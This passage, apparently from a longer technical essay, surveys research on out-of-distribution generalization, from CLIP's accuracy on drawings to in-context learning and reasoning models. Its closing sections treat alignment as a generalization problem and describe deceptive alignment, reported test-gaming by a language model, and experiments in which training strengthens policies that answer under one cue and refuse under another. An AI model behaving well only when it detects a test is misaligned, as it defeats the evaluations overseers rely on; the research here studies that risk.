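For each test image, the researchers then found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to all the sets they compared. For a test set of sketches, the filtering removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and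 other renditions, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing the close matches to six test sets at once took out 12.4 million images and lowered accuracy to 44.1% on the sketches and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. The close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the images least like the tests contributed almost nothing, since CLIP did about as well after the researchers removed roughly half of the 200 million images, starting with the least similar.

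This method leaves many drawings in the training set. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, it removes the most similar dog sketches but keeps less similar ones, along with sketches of cats and horses.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style from the training data instead. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the image kept the fine texture of a photo. They then trained classifiers to sort the other images, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images placed in a category belonged there. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they found that the training set pruned in 2023 still contained more than 11 million renditions.

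The table shows CLIP's accuracy after training on different sets of 57 million images. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

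A CLIP model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on a random sample, though it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio between the two models' accuracies on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photos did not make up for the missing drawings. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's success on drawings comes from drawings in its training data. Removing all of them may have an even larger effect, because a filter with 98% precision could still let through about a million images that aren't natural.

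Some ability does carry over from photos, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. In the same study, models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

About 8% to 14% of the random sample consists of renditions. If a test set contains only renditions, the ratio of training to test probability for the event "the image is a rendition" is therefore about 0.08 to 0.14. That is low, but enough data can make up for it, as in the Waterbirds experiments. When the ratio is close to 0, the theorems give no guarantee for a classifier that depends on style. For example, a network trained on photos may identify animals partly by the texture of their fur, which a line drawing doesn't show.

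The two studies are compatible. In the first, CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from the millions that remained, even if the closest sketches of a particular object had been removed. In the second, it had almost no examples of the style to learn from. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can learn to recognize a sketch of a dog from photos of dogs and sketches of cats, which would require the kind of structure that lets additive rules extend to new combinations.

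### What similar images show about overlap

A training image that nearly duplicates a test image and has a correct caption is good evidence of overlap for that test image, because the two images share almost every feature, relevant or not. Lower cosine similarities are harder to interpret, because they combine all the features in the representation.

Suppose the animal accounts for 10% of each vector's squared length and the scene for the other 90%, in perpendicular directions. If different animals are also perpendicular to each other, as are different scenes, a dog on a beach has a similarity of 0.9 to a cat on the same beach but only 0.1 to a dog in an unrelated scene, so its nearest neighbor shows the wrong animal. A classifier that uses only the animal's part of the vector would still recognize the dog on the beach, however unusual the scene. Overall similarity can therefore be high when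 the relevant features don't overlap and low when they overlap perfectly.

Similarity to a single training image also doesn't measure probability. The weight ratio depends on how often each kind of image occurs in training, but a nearest neighbor shows only that a similar image occurred at least once. That image's caption may be wrong or omit the object.

### Test images that pretraining had not aligned with their labels

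Teterwak, Saito and colleagues found in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) that nearest-neighbor similarity only weakly predicted success after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of labeled data). They used DomainBed, a benchmark whose data sets each contain several kinds of images, such as photos, clip art and sketches. Researchers fine-tune a model on all but one kind and test it on the kind left out.

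The researchers proposed a different predictor, the alignment score, which is the cosine between CLIP's representations of a test image and of a text naming its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so they could compute the score before any fine-tuning. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label in writing. They then split the rest into two groups at 0.21. The table gives average accuracy over five data sets.

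| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the original CLIP | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

No method without access to the test domain scored above 57.2% on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalize.

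Part of the difference must come from the poorly aligned images being harder in themselves, because even a model trained on images from the test domain (last row) does 15 points worse on them. In many of these images the labeled object is small, as when a photo labeled "car" mostly shows historical buildings. A fairer measure of the damage from the shift is the gap between CLIPood and the model trained on the test domain, which is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones.

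Much of the shortfall comes from one data set of camera-trap photos, where CLIPood correctly classifies 19.9% of the poorly aligned images and the other model 83.2%. Without that data set, the pattern remains but is much weaker, with average shortfalls of 0.4 and 7.6 points.

The alignment score nearly measures whether CLIP already classifies the image correctly, because CLIP chooses the label with the highest cosine similarity to the image. The result therefore mainly means that fine-tuning on other kinds of images seldom corrects the errors left by pretraining. The score can't be used to test for overlap in advance, because computing it for new images requires their labels.

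### How much of the task space training must cover

In artificial tasks, researchers can set the coverage of the training distribution exactly. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each task was a rule y = w · x, where w is a direction in ten dimensions. A Transformer saw 49 examples of x and y, then had to predict y for a new x.

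The w of every training task lay within an angle φ of one fixed direction. The researchers trained 12 networks, with φ ranging from 15° to 180°, where 180° covers every direction. When φ was well below 120°, the networks did well only on tasks like those in training. When φ was about 120° or more, they did well on all tasks, including those with w almost opposite to the fixed direction. With noise in the examples, this change happened at about 135°.

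These angles cover more of the task range than they seem to. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so 78% of all directions lie within 105° of it, about 94% within 120°, and more than 99% within 135°. The networks therefore needed training on nearly the whole range of tasks.

Even so, the networks handled the directions left out of training, which had a weight ratio of 0. A method such as least squares, which finds the w that best fits the examples, works for every direction. A network trained on a narrow range can do better than least squares when it has few examples, because its predictions can rely on w lying in that range. This advantage shrinks as the range widens. As with the straight line through two taxi fares, success outside the training range depends on a structure that all the tasks share.

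Work on language models also finds that coverage matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, varied the task, length and format of the problems, and found that step-by-step reasoning was brittle outside the training distribution. Those models were trained on far less varied data than commercial ones, so the result doesn't show where a commercial model would fail. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could reliably carry a skill over to a new context only if pretraining had included a small but sufficient amount of that context.

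More information in each input can do harm, though. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve subproblems separately with models that keep a whole chain of reasoning in context. Keeping the whole chain can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one. In the terms of the sparse theorems, the learned rule has more features to depend on, and any of them may shift.

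### Alignment as out-of-distribution generalization

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Aaronson argues in *Theory and AI Alignment* that, from a certain perspective, this is a problem of out-of-distribution generalization. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest. It may act that way after release, or it may have given those answers only because it was being tested. The test results fit both possibilities, and without theorems about prompts unlike those in training, it is hard even to begin to tell them apart.

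Aaronson had made the connection to Goodman earlier, in slides for a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*. He described "grue" as a much simpler scenario than deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while having other goals. He suggested sparsity as the key to the solution.

Let t be a cue that is 0 in every test and 1 in real use, and let h be the rule that determines how the model behaves. The intended behavior f doesn't depend on t. If h doesn't either, and the features that f and h use have the same distribution in tests and in real use, then by Theorem 3 of Aaronson and colleagues, the model has the same failure rate in both. If h depends on t, then A contains a frozen feature and the theorem doesn't guarantee this. This matches the pixel example, with "behaves well" in place of x and "behaves well only when tested" in place of x XOR y.

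A preference for sparse rules would favor the first of these, and the experiments with frozen bits found a similar preference in several kinds of network. But by its last stage of training, a language model has already learned from a lot of text in which signs of testing vary, so the cue is not necessarily frozen over its whole training. Sparsity also doesn't help if "the answer is true" and "the grader will accept the answer" coincide in every test, like the dog and the indoor scene.

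Some AI failures don't involve a distribution shift. Developers may see a problem in testing and release the model anyway, or the problem may be too rare to appear in the tests. Harm can also come from the interaction of many systems that each behave well alone. Aaronson's argument concerns the failures that no number of good test results can rule out.

### Recognizing a test and behaving differently

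Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that there is extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. They cite Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 system cards, which are reports the company publishes with its models. They also cite Greenblatt and Pan, who argued in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's gaming of tests seriously undermines alignment evaluations, and that training on such evaluations seems to be the cause. Other work from 2026 reports models reasoning about whether they are in a test and what would score best.

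A model that can tell tests from real use works as a domain classifier. If it correctly classifies 80% of an equal mix of the two, the total variation distance between their distributions is at least 0.6. The model may still behave the same way in both, so recognizing a test doesn't by itself make the results misleading. To find out whether its behavior depends on the cues that distinguish tests from real use, researchers have to change those cues and keep the request the same.

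Barzdukas and colleagues built small language models to depend on a cue, the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the start of each multiple-choice question. They first trained a model to imitate two characters in equal proportions. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labeled B fell from 40% to 0%. Training on B instead had the reverse effect.

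The model still had the ability to answer, since the questions were the same. Training had selected Alice, who earned more reward on A. The result also held for three other models, and when the two distributions were different sets of questions without artificial labels. Because the researchers built in the dependence on the cue, the experiments show that training can strengthen such a dependence, but not how often it arises naturally.

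A simple model explains the selection. Suppose that a language model acts according to policy i with probability wᵢ, that this policy earns an average reward rᵢ, and that R is the average over all policies. If training adjusts the logarithms of the weights by gradient ascent, the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward r\* approaches 0. For two policies i and j that both earn r\*,

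rate of change of ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − R).

This is positive whenever wᵢ is larger than wⱼ and R is still below r\*. So when two policies do equally well on the training data, training increases the lead of the one that was already more common. If a policy that depends on the cue starts out ahead of one that doesn't, training on tests where they tie will only increase its lead.

### More realistic tests

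One reply is that developers can restore overlap by making some of their tests realistic. If a tenth of the tests come from exactly the same distribution as real use, the weight ratio is at least 0.1, so the failure rate in real use is at most ten times the rate in the tests. If 3,000 tests from this mix produce no failures, the failure rate in the tests is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the rate in real use is below about 1%.

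Getting a useful bound from tests that are only nearly realistic is much harder. If the best possible classifier can correctly tell tests from real cases 55% of the time, the total variation distance between them is 0.1, so the model could fail in 10% of real cases without failing in any test. To rule out an increase in the failure rate of more than one in 10,000, the best classifier would have to be right at most 50.005% of the time. Confirming that for even a single classifier would take on the order of 100 million comparisons.

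The date is another obstacle, because real use always comes after the tests. Barzdukas and colleagues studied this using questions labeled by year and a model that initially imitated three policies. It followed a policy of answering questions up to 2024 and refusing later ones 80% of the time, and equivalent policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 15% and 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning on questions from 2025, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, although the 2026 policy would have earned the same reward. The formula predicts this because the 2025 policy was initially more common than the 2026 policy. After further training on questions from 2026, the model followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions from 2027 was 0 throughout.

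No policy in the mixture answered questions from 2027, so selecting among those policies could not have produced a different result. The experiment shows that regular updates on recent tasks do not necessarily remove a dependence on the date. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest keeping signs of the date out of prompts. This would help with explicit date labels, but a question about recent news still reveals roughly when someone asked it.

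Some differences can't be removed safely. For example, a test of whether a model would misuse control of a power grid can't give it control of a real one. If the model's behavior depends on any sign that the grid is simulated, that sign is a frozen feature in every such test.
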